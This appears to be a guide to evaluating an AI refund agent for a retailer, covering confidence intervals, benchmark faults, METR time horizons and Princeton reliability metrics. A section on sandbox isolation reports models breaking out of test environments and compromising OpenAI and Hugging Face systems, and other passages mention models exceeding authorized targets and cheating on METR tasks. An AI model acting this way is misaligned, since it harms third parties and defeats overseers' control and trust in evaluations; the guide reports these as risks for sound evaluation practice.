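The retailer draws 200 of its past cases at random, replays them in a sandbox and runs each one five times. Only 5% of its cases take a clerk more than an hour, so the sample contains ten of these long cases, along with 140 short and 50 medium ones. An agent that failed all ten long cases could still score 95% overall, so the memo should report each group separately.

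Suppose the agent completes six of the ten long cases on the first run. Its observed success rate is 60%, but another ten cases might have given a different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a method that, over many repeated samples, would capture the true rate about 95% of the time. For small samples, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

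Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 10, the interval runs from roughly 31% to 83%. The true rate could plausibly be one in three or four in five, and a decision-maker would treat an agent very differently at those two rates. Sixty successes in 100 long cases would narrow the interval to about 50% to 69%. The retailer handles 500 long cases a month, so it has enough to add more of them to the test. It would then have to weight the three groups by their real shares when calculating the overall rate.

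The five runs cannot stand in for more cases. Ten cases run five times make 50 runs, and 30 successes in 50 independent trials would give an interval of 46% to 72%. But the runs aren't independent. If one customer's dispute involves a confusing invoice, it will confuse the agent in most of the five runs. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (cases × runs) / (1 + (runs − 1) × ρ)

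The correlation ρ is 0 if runs of the same case are no more alike than runs of different cases, and 1 if every run of a case ends the same way. At ρ = 0.5, the 50 runs give as much information as about 17 independent cases, and the interval is 37% to 79%. At ρ = 1, they give only as much as ten. The retailer can use repeated runs to check whether the agent handles the same case the same way each time, but not to learn how it handles disputes outside the sample.

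Published scores have the same limit. Removing the faulty tasks from τ-bench left 26, and the best agent on Princeton's leaderboard for *τ-bench (airline, clean)* scored 83.1% over five runs of each task. The top score on all 50 tasks, in *τ-bench (airline, original)*, was 58.8%. Some of that difference may be because the faulty tasks were also harder. If each of the 26 tasks counts only once, the interval around 83.1% is about 65% to 93%, too wide to separate the top agent from the next two, at 80.8% and 78.5%.

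Rare failures need a different calculation. Suppose the agent leaks no customer's address in any of the 200 cases. If its true leak rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 200 clean cases, the bound is about 1.5%, which would still allow 150 leaks in a month of 10,000 cases. The retailer would need 3,000 clean cases to lower the bound to 0.1%, or ten leaks a month. For this risk, it is better to rely on the control in the register, which lets the harness open only orders from the sender's own account, and to test that control directly.

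The rule also helps with vendors' claims of zero failures. After an incident described below, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 0% for Astra, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. A 0% result would leave an upper bound of 6% on the true rate if there were 50 attempts, and 0.3% if there were 1,000. The memo should quote the number of attempts with the percentage, and leave the bound blank if the vendor won't supply that number.

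All these calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample of the work the agent will do. If the engineers pick tidy emails, or if every case comes from a quiet month before the holiday returns begin, the interval will overstate the agent's reliability, and no formula can correct it.

### Who ran the test, and what they tested

OpenAI designed, ran and published the test of whether Astra stays within its authorized target. OpenAI also sells the model, so it benefits from a good score, though that doesn't make the result false. For each result, the memo should record who chose the tasks, who ran them, who paid and who could have stopped publication.

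The memo should also give the version of the benchmark, as well as those of the model and harness. The original τ-bench repository now carries a warning that its tasks are out of date. According to *Tau-Bench Explained*, a guide from the software vendor Future AGI, the 2026 successor contains more than 75 task fixes, so two agents with "τ-bench scores" may have been tested on different tasks. Benchmarks also become less accurate when the things they depend on change. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, had broken because websites had changed since its release. As a result, one agent's score on the web-browser tasks was 28 percentage points too low.

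The retailer then has to compare the test with production. The simulated customers in τ-bench may write more clearly than someone who is angry and typing on a phone. Replaying real emails helps, but a recorded customer can't answer a new question from the agent. The memo should list such differences and estimate whether each one raises or lowers the result. For example, recorded emails probably make long disputes look harder than they are when the agent asks a sensible question and gets no reply.

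### Whether the test stayed inside its sandbox

In 2026 some agents under test reached real systems outside their test environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-documented case. In July, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main one was a highly capable, unreleased research model.

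Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Axios also reported that the agents had accessed other third-party environments. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to analyse the event. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited their analysis to July 7–13. Even an accurate review of that week would leave open what happened in the weeks before, when the warnings came.

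A refund agent has a much narrower job than a model in a cybersecurity evaluation, and it is unlikely to attack another company. But the retailer can't assume that a test environment is isolated just because its engineers call it a sandbox. A more ordinary mistake, such as copying a live payment key into the test settings, could send real money to customers. An agent with unexpected outside access might also find answers it was supposed to work out, which would make its score unreliable.

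The memo should explain how the engineers isolated the tests, listing the networks, accounts and outside services the agent could reach and confirming that its payment and email credentials did not work in production. Someone other than the engineer who built the sandbox should check those limits before the first run. The memo should name who watched for warnings during the tests and who had the authority to stop them.

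### Grading the evidence

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ranked the evidence they used to check their auditor, giving the most weight to cases in which practitioners had independently repaired or abandoned a faulty benchmark, because those people had something at stake and weren't trying to evaluate the auditor. The memo can likewise give more weight to agent test results that come from the retailer's own work and from people who gain nothing from a high score. The five grades below are a scale for this memo and do not come from any standard.

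The author should grade each number separately, and lower the grade by one if the model or harness has since changed or if nobody has checked the answer key. The grade does not measure precision, so the long-case result of six successes in ten would get grade 4 but still need its interval of 31% to 83% beside it. Grade 5 evidence is also not the best for every risk. A month of live cases without a hijacking may only mean that nobody tried, so the retailer also needs sandbox tests in which attackers revise their attempts.

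| Grade | Evidence | What the memo records | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A vendor's claim without a published method | The claim, its date and who made it | A decision to test the agent |
| 2 | A developer's own test with a published method | Model version, harness, number of tasks and scoring rules | A shortlist of models |
| 3 | An outside group's test on a public benchmark with audited tasks | Benchmark version, known faults, and who set the scope and paid | A comparison between models |
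| 4 | The retailer's sandbox test, with its own cases and its production harness | How staff chose the cases and checked the key, the interval for each result, and how engineers isolated the test | A live pilot with tight limits |
| 5 | A monitored pilot on live cases | Dates, number of cases, the share that staff checked, incidents and any changes during the pilot | Wider authority for the kinds of case in the pilot |

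## The longest task the agent can be trusted with

An agent's task horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take that person two hours. A vendor may well quote such a figure, since horizons are easy to understand and have grown quickly. The retailer needs a horizon measured on its own refund cases, at a much higher success rate, to know the longest case it can hand over without expecting a clerk to redo the work.

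### How METR measures a horizon

Most published horizons come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates as it tests new models. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can score. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to finish as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. The agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and staff check them for cheating.

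METR plots the agent's success against the logarithm of the time a human takes to do each task, so going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as the same step as going from 10 hours to 20. It fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A horizon is measured by how long the task would take a person. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can work unattended for 16 hours. METR also counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. By the same rule, the retailer's monthly caseload is mostly a 12-minute task done 10,000 times. A case that stays open for three days while the customer looks for a receipt is still a 12-minute case if the clerk only works on it for 12 minutes.

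The 50% success rate at the horizon is also an average, and the rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The long end of the scale is based on few measurements. When METR released version 1.1 of its task suite in January 2026, 31 of the 228 tasks were ones that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Switching to the new suite also raised GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered that of one GPT-4 version by 57%, although neither model had changed.

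### From 50% success to 99%

No retailer would accept an agent that gets half its refunds wrong. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to METR's graph in general on the same grounds, arguing that a 50% bar does not address reliable performance at all. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but one wrong refund in five is still far too many. A memo writer may be tempted to use the fitted curve to work out the horizon at 95% or 99%.

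The curve has the formula

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h₅₀)ᵏ)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At the 80% horizon, P is 0.8, so (h₈₀/h₅₀)ᵏ must equal 1/4. Solving for k gives

k = ln 4 / ln(h₅₀/h₈₀).

In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more for 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes for 80%. If the 50% horizon, h₅₀, is exactly 16 hours, then k, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, is about 0.84. The horizon at success rate p is then h₅₀ × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/k), which gives about 30 minutes at 95% and 4 minutes at 99%.

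In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord observed that a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need for the task also explained METR's data well. Under that rule an agent has a half-life, and its chance of success is P(t) = 0.5^(t/h₅₀). The table applies both formulas to a 50% horizon of 16 hours to show how their answers differ.

| Success rate | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
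| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 95% | 30 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |

The logistic column matches METR's 80% figure because it was calculated using that figure. At 95% and 99%, neither column is a measurement. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could change the result substantially. For example, if one task in 100 has a wrong answer key, even a perfect agent scores 99%.

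METR (2026) acknowledged a further problem with the logistic curve in a January note on the limits of its method. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit its top and bottom separately, and an agent that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The 95% horizon can fall for the same reason. Suppose Mythos's true 50% horizon was 32 hours and its 80% horizon was still 3 hours 6 minutes. The value of k would drop to 0.59, and the 95% horizon would fall from 30 minutes to about 13 only because the agent had done better on long tasks.

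Claude Opus 4.5 is a more extreme case. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, then the highest on record, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Those figures give a k of 0.58, a 95% horizon of under two minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which is too short to be a task. The memo shouldn't include a 95% or 99% horizon calculated from a 50% one.

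### What the re-analyses add

Statisticians have reanalyzed METR's public data several times in 2026. The most useful result for the retailer comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which drops the assumption that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. The paper estimates each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI models and compares it with the human time. The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. The paper's curves also predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's did, especially for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

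Most of the retailer's cases take a clerk between 2 and 30 minutes. Refunds aren't software tasks, so the flat stretch may lie elsewhere or not exist. But the finding is a good reason to sort test failures by type of case as well as by length.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four models that match METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts of future growth. Moss also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, which changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. This happens because the curve for a typical two-hour task is steeper than one averaged over easy and hard two-hour tasks, and the steeper curve has a longer 80% horizon. The retailer needs the averaged curve because it has to take whatever customers send.

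Researchers also disagree about whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. A k below 1 seems to show that it does, and Ord concluded the same in February 2026, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve can't establish this. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a one-hour half-life and the other half a ten-hour half-life, and the failure rate never changes within any task. Across all tasks, 28% of runs fail in the first hour, 22% of the remaining runs fail in the second, and 16% of those still remaining fail in the third. The overall rate falls only because runs on the harder tasks tend to fail sooner, so a growing share of the remaining runs are on easier tasks.

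Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. Zhao used them and found no evidence of a declining failure rate for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results suggested that the rate rises with length. In the newer data, that finding disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people. The paper is a single-author preprint, AI tools did much of its mathematics and code, and its conclusions depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. Still, the retailer has no basis for assuming that an agent is less likely to fail once it is 40 minutes' worth of work into a dispute.

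### METR's figures in 2026

During 2026, the best agents became too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks remained that could show where it would fail. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May, it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

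The treatment of cheating then mattered even more than the choice of tasks. In June, METR estimated 11 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if runs in which the model had cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Another way of handling those runs gave 71 hours. METR did not regard the figures as robust. A vendor could mislead a buyer by quoting the highest figure, even if the quotation was accurate.

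METR published its next update on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models' abilities in work related to AI research and development, and its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite's tasks are more open-ended and much longer than the old one's. Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

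That rate means a doubling about every 110 days. In January, METR had calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, so the November figure continues the earlier trend without speeding up further. METR's headline horizons use a 50% success rate, so a horizon of a work week does not mean a week of dependable work. Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that longer tasks might not follow the same relationship between human time and difficulty. If they don't, a doubling at 40 hours may not represent the same improvement as a doubling at four.

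The results on judgment were weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

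The accounts differ slightly on how far short the models fell. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, while Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. In both accounts, the models did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

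A refund for a torn jacket is closer to the work that agents do well, because a written policy determines the outcome and the retailer can check the ledger to see whether the agent paid. But in a dispute over a lost parcel, the clerk may have to decide whether a customer's story is plausible and whether a loyal buyer deserves an exception. The retailer's longest cases probably also need the most judgment, so a horizon measured on software tasks is likely to overstate how well the agent can handle them.

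### What developers see in their own work

AI companies now publish success rates for agents on their employees' real tasks, and these rates are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, covers tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents between March and October.

| Estimated human working time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
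| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A single horizon for "AI research" would therefore not describe any of these three kinds of work well.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses this data and a similar chart that Google published with its Gemini Argon model to compare real work with METR's scale. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the one OpenAI reports because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. METR had not measured the newest models, so Naam estimated their METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities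 Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the real-work figures.

Part of the gap arises because the two scales are based on different people's time. METR uses professionals who are new to each project, whom it compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and it says its times are probably longer than someone who already knew the project would need. OpenAI's researchers do know their projects. According to Naam, the difference could be as much as tenfold. If so, 16 minutes of an insider's work might correspond to 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale, which would leave a gap of three or four times to explain.

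The tasks differ as well. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks are easier than ordinary work. A program can score every task, none involves other agents, few require the agent to use a scarce resource efficiently, and very few punish a single mistake. At OpenAI, a researcher may write a vague request, change the goal halfway through or reject code that passes its tests. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program scores it.

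METR's defenders can fairly reply that it never claimed otherwise. METR says on its page that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs, and that horizons on all economically valuable work probably range over several orders of magnitude. Its defenders put more weight on the trend than on the level. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields. A LessWrong post, *how to game the metr plot*, criticizes the graph, but a commenter there argues that many different curves fit the data and all produce the same exponential trend. If that is right, a thirtyfold gap is only five doublings, or about a year and a half at 3.6 months each.

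Naam disputes the trend too, arguing that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. The figures in the table above suggest that both sides could be partly right. Placing each success rate at the middle of its band and drawing METR's type of curve through the two points gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from 13 minutes to 16. These are rough estimates from two data points for each month, and the 80% values are extrapolations of the kind this section has warned against. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved. Still, OpenAI's data give a buyer some reason to doubt METR's expectation that horizons at higher success rates will follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon.

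The retailer's situation resembles OpenAI's more than METR's because its clerks know the policy and the order system, its customers write vague emails, and some requests have no good answer. The retailer should expect its agent's horizon, measured by how long tasks take a clerk, to be much shorter than the published one.

### Setting the retailer's own limit

The retailer can measure a limit directly by grouping its test results into bands by how long a clerk needs for each case. These times should come from records of active work on the case, not from the gap between opening and closing a ticket. Before the test, the retailer sets a pass mark, here 85% success in every band, based on how many failures its staff could find and repair in a month.

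The table shows the results of the first run of the 200 sandbox cases. The last column applies each failure rate to the month's caseload, assuming the agent handled every case.

| Time a clerk needs | Test cases | Success | 95% interval | Expected failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 140 | 96% | 91% to 98% | 280 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 50 | 88% | 76% to 94% | 300 |
| More than 60 minutes | 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% | 200 |

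The longest band fails because even the top of its interval is below 85%, so the retailer excludes cases that would take a clerk more than an hour. These are only 5% of the caseload, but excluding them prevents 200 of the 780 expected failures, about a quarter.

The middle band passes on its observed success rate, though its true rate could be as low as 76%. A stricter retailer would require the lower end of the interval to be above 85%, which would take about 550 test cases at an 88% success rate. The retailer in the example keeps the middle band provisionally and adds test cases during a live pilot.

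If a vendor had offered Mythos's published curve in place of this test, the formula would have predicted about 98% success on a 12-minute case and 85% on a two-hour case. That 85% would have just met the pass mark, so the retailer would have kept the agent on the long cases.

The retailer should also check what the six failures in the shortest band have in common. If five of them involve orders paid partly with a gift card, the problem is gift cards, and lowering the time limit would send thousands of easy cases back to clerks without fixing it. The retailer should instead exclude all such orders, regardless of how long they take.

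A limit in minutes is hard to apply because the length of a case isn't known when the email arrives. Engineers have to replace the one-hour limit with signs that the harness can check. For example, the harness could send a case straight to staff if the customer reports a lost parcel, mentions more than one order or has already written twice about the same problem. Engineers can test these rules on past cases for which they know how long a clerk took. If the rules catch 450 of the 500 long cases in a month, the other 50 still reach the agent, and if it succeeds on 60% of those, about 20 will go wrong.

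The harness therefore needs a second check while the agent works. It can count tool calls and customer replies, and pass the case to a clerk once the count exceeds what a case of under an hour normally needs. Stopping the agent late is still better than letting it continue, unless there is evidence that agents get safer as a task goes on.

The memo's entry on task length could read:

> The agent may handle refund cases that an experienced clerk would finish within 60 minutes. In our sandbox test, it completed 96% of cases under 15 minutes and 88% of cases between 15 and 60 minutes, against a pass mark of 85%. It completed six of ten longer cases, so staff will handle cases over 60 minutes. The harness identifies these using the attached list of rules, and also hands over any case that exceeds its limit on tool calls. The 88% result is provisional until we have tested 550 cases.

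When a vendor announces a new model with twice the horizon, the retailer can reconsider the limit by repeating the test with at least 100 long cases. If the new agent completed 90 of 100, the interval would run from about 83% to 94%, and the retailer could consider a small live pilot of cases over an hour.

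## Whether the agent succeeds every time and fails safely

Excluding cases over an hour leaves the refund agent with 9,500 cases a month. It completes 93.9% of them, so the retailer should expect about 580 failures a month. The refunds manager can't tell from that average how serious the failures are, or whether they fall on recognizable kinds of case or on customers at random. A needless question to a customer and a $200 payment on a claim the policy excludes can each count as one failure, though the payment does much more harm.

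Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton sort these differences into four dimensions of reliability, which they found recurring in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering. Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still succeeds when the wording changes or a tool breaks. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does. The study covers ordinary use and accidental faults, but not attacks.

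### What Princeton tested

Rabanser and colleagues' February 2026 draft covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 18 months. The later version, for the ICML machine-learning conference, covers 15 models released over 24 months, the newest in May 2026. Both versions use τ-bench and GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The conference version uses 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors.

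After five ordinary runs of each task, the team changed the conditions. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five ways, with the abbreviations and typos of someone typing in a hurry. Test software injected faults such as time-outs into 20% of tool calls, and in separate runs it renamed fields and changed date formats. After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the logs for broken rules.

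Accuracy rose much faster than reliability in both versions. The overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely changed on GAIA. The three developers' models scored about the same. The team also publishes its results on a dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The dashboard's page for GPT-5.5, Princeton's *Agent*, lists a reliability score of 0.89 on one benchmark, where the model completed 79.5% of tasks, and 0.79 on the other, where it completed 62.8%.

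Whether the gains are "small" depends partly on what they are measured against. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line through their first results would reach 100% reliability in three years. They doubt progress will stay linear, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also concede that unpredictable failures would stop mattering if they were rare enough, and put the necessary accuracy at 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised high-stakes work. At 99.9%, the refund agent would fail about ten times a month. A single small refund isn't high-stakes, so the retailer could accept more failures than that, but 580 is far more than ten.

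### Five successes in a row

Developers summarize repeated runs in two ways that are easy to confuse. pass@k is the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it completes every time. If p is the agent's success rate on one case and its runs are independent, then

pass@k = the average over all cases of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = the average over all cases of pᵏ

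Princeton's *Key Findings* reports a substantial gap between the two for every model. Pass@k is a reasonable measure for a programmer, who can ask for five versions of a function and keep the one that works. The retailer can't do that with refunds, because the agent may already have paid the money on its first attempt.

The retailer ran each of its 190 in-scope test cases five times. Suppose the average success rate over those runs was also 93.9%. If every case were equally hard and the runs were independent, the agent would complete 0.939⁵, or 73%, of cases all five times (pass^5), while pass@5 would round to 100%. If instead the agent always got the same result on the same case, pass^5 would equal the average, 93.9%. The real pass^5 should lie between 73% and 93.9%.

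Suppose 162 of the retailer's 190 cases, or 85%, succeed in all five runs. The 950 runs contain about 58 failures. If failures were independent, they would have affected about 51 cases, but they affected only 28, so they cluster. The difference between short and medium cases explains very little of this clustering, because with success rates of 96% for short cases and 88% for medium ones, independent runs would still give a pass^5 of only 74%.

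Clustering helps the retailer only if staff can recognize the difficult cases before the agent acts on them. If 20 of the 28 are gift-card orders, the harness can send all gift-card orders to people. If the 28 have nothing visible in common, the retailer can't pick out the hard cases in tomorrow's email. Passing all five runs doesn't prove the other 162 cases safe either, because a case on which the agent succeeds 90% of the time still has a 59% chance of passing all five.

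A real customer's case normally runs once, so the chance that the customer gets the right result is still 93.9%, not the pass^5 figure. But pass^5 shows how often the result depends on chance, which matters when two customers with identical torn jackets compare their results. pass@k is also useful because a dishonest customer can try again. If the agent wrongly pays a certain false claim one time in five, a customer has a 36% chance of being paid at least once in two attempts and a 67% chance in five. That is a good reason to keep the rule that sends a case to staff once a customer has written twice about the same problem.

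Rabanser and colleagues use a different measure, outcome consistency:

C = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs end the same way and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2, because its five runs would sometimes agree by chance. The 30% to 75% range in the team's February summary predates a correction to this calculation, so it isn't comparable with newer scores.

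The outcome consistency formula gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every time. In Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a 2024 model completes only 20.5% of tasks but scores 0.761 for outcome consistency. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a similar score, 0.795, for a model that completes 60.3%. Both accuracy figures look like counts out of 78, which would mean three runs of the 26 tasks instead of the paper's five, so small differences between models mean little. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* also ranks an agent with 20% accuracy above one with 74.7%. For a memo, pass^5 is the better number because consistent failure can't raise it.

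Buying a larger model won't necessarily make the agent more consistent. The study found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. Engineers also can't remove the variation by setting temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero. The team did this wherever a model allowed it, and results still varied. It attributes the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and changing server load.

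Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. A refund agent that sometimes pays before it looks for earlier refunds could refund a customer twice, so it is safer for the harness to make that check before every payment.

### Rewording and broken tools

The study measures robustness as a ratio:

R = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions, with a maximum of 1

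On this measure, agents handled broken tools better than reworded instructions. In the first eight rows of Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the ratios run from 0.97 to 1.00 for injected faults and from 0.84 to 0.98 for reworded instructions. GPT-5.2's ratio for rewording was 0.872, so its accuracy fell from 60.3% to about 52.6%. Several models had larger drops on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to run the wrong web search.

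The high fault scores are partly due to an easy test. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software itself retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten survives all three retries, so the agent sees an error on roughly 2% of its calls, although the headline rate is 20%. The calls that do fail in the test also have no effect on the outside world. A refund agent faces a worse fault, in which the payment goes through but the confirmation is lost. The retailer should simulate that fault and check the ledger for double payments.

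The rewording test also has a weakness, because a rewrite can change how hard the task is. In one of the paper's sample questions, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One sample rewrite names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant.

The retailer replays real emails, so its 93.9% success rate already reflects typos and half-finished sentences. It still doesn't know whether the agent would give the same answer if a customer worded the same claim differently. To test this, a language model can rewrite each test email several ways, and a clerk can check that the order number, the damage and the request are unchanged. If the ratio of the agent's success rate on reworded emails to its original rate were 0.87, it would succeed on about 82% of reworded emails. At that rate, it would fail roughly 1,740 times a month,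 three times the original estimate. Some of the rewrites should be in poor English so the retailer can check whether the agent treats customers who write that way worse.

### Confidence and the escalation threshold

An agent that can tell when it is likely to be wrong could hand those cases to a clerk. To be useful for this, its confidence must be well calibrated and discriminate well. Good calibration means, for example, that about 80% of the cases where the agent reports 80% confidence succeed. Good discrimination means that the agent reports higher confidence on the cases it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. If an agent succeeds on about 94% of refunds and reports 94% confidence on every one, it is almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no use for choosing which cases to check.

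To score calibration, the study sorts tasks into bands by stated confidence:

calibration = 1 − the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, weighted by the number of tasks in each band

For discrimination it uses AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score combines the two properties:

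Brier score = 1 − the average of (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, though agents remain overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but has stalled or got worse on GAIA. GPT-5.2 had an AUROC of only 0.567 on the airline tasks. An older entry, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives 0.747 for the same model with more reasoning effort, so the reasoning setting may matter as much as the model.

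The most discouraging result for the retailer is that, on τ-bench, most models did no better by setting aside the tasks they were least sure of than they would have by setting tasks aside at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly.

The study measures overall predictability with the Brier score, which can hide this problem. Rabanser and colleagues meant their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but this one rises with accuracy even if the agent gets no better at telling when it is wrong. GPT-5.2 scored 0.695 on the airline tasks, but would have scored 0.761 by reporting 60% confidence every time. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on the benchmark where it completed 79.5% of tasks, which is about what it would have scored by reporting 80% confidence every time.

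An escalation threshold is the confidence level below which the harness blocks the agent's action and sends the case to a person. The Princeton team asked for confidence after the task was over, which is too late for a refund. The retailer's harness has to ask once the agent has decided what to do but before it pays. Suppose the first run of the 190 cases gave these results:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Failures | Actual success |
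|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 70% to 84% | 12 | 3 | 75% |
| 85% to 94% | 54 | 2 | 96% |
| 95% or more | 114 | 2 | 98% |

Where to put the threshold depends on how much work a mistake causes. If handling a case takes a clerk H minutes and repairing a failed one takes F minutes, handing it over saves time when

(1 − p) × F > H, or p < 1 − H/F

where p is the agent's actual success rate on cases like it. If a repair takes five times as long as handling the case properly, the cut-off is 80%. The two lower bands fall below it, so the retailer sets the threshold at a stated confidence of 85%. Clerks then take 22 of the 190 cases, including eight of the 12 failures. Choosing 22 cases at random would have caught one or two. Over a month, about 1,100 more cases would go to clerks and expected failures would fall from 580 to about 190.

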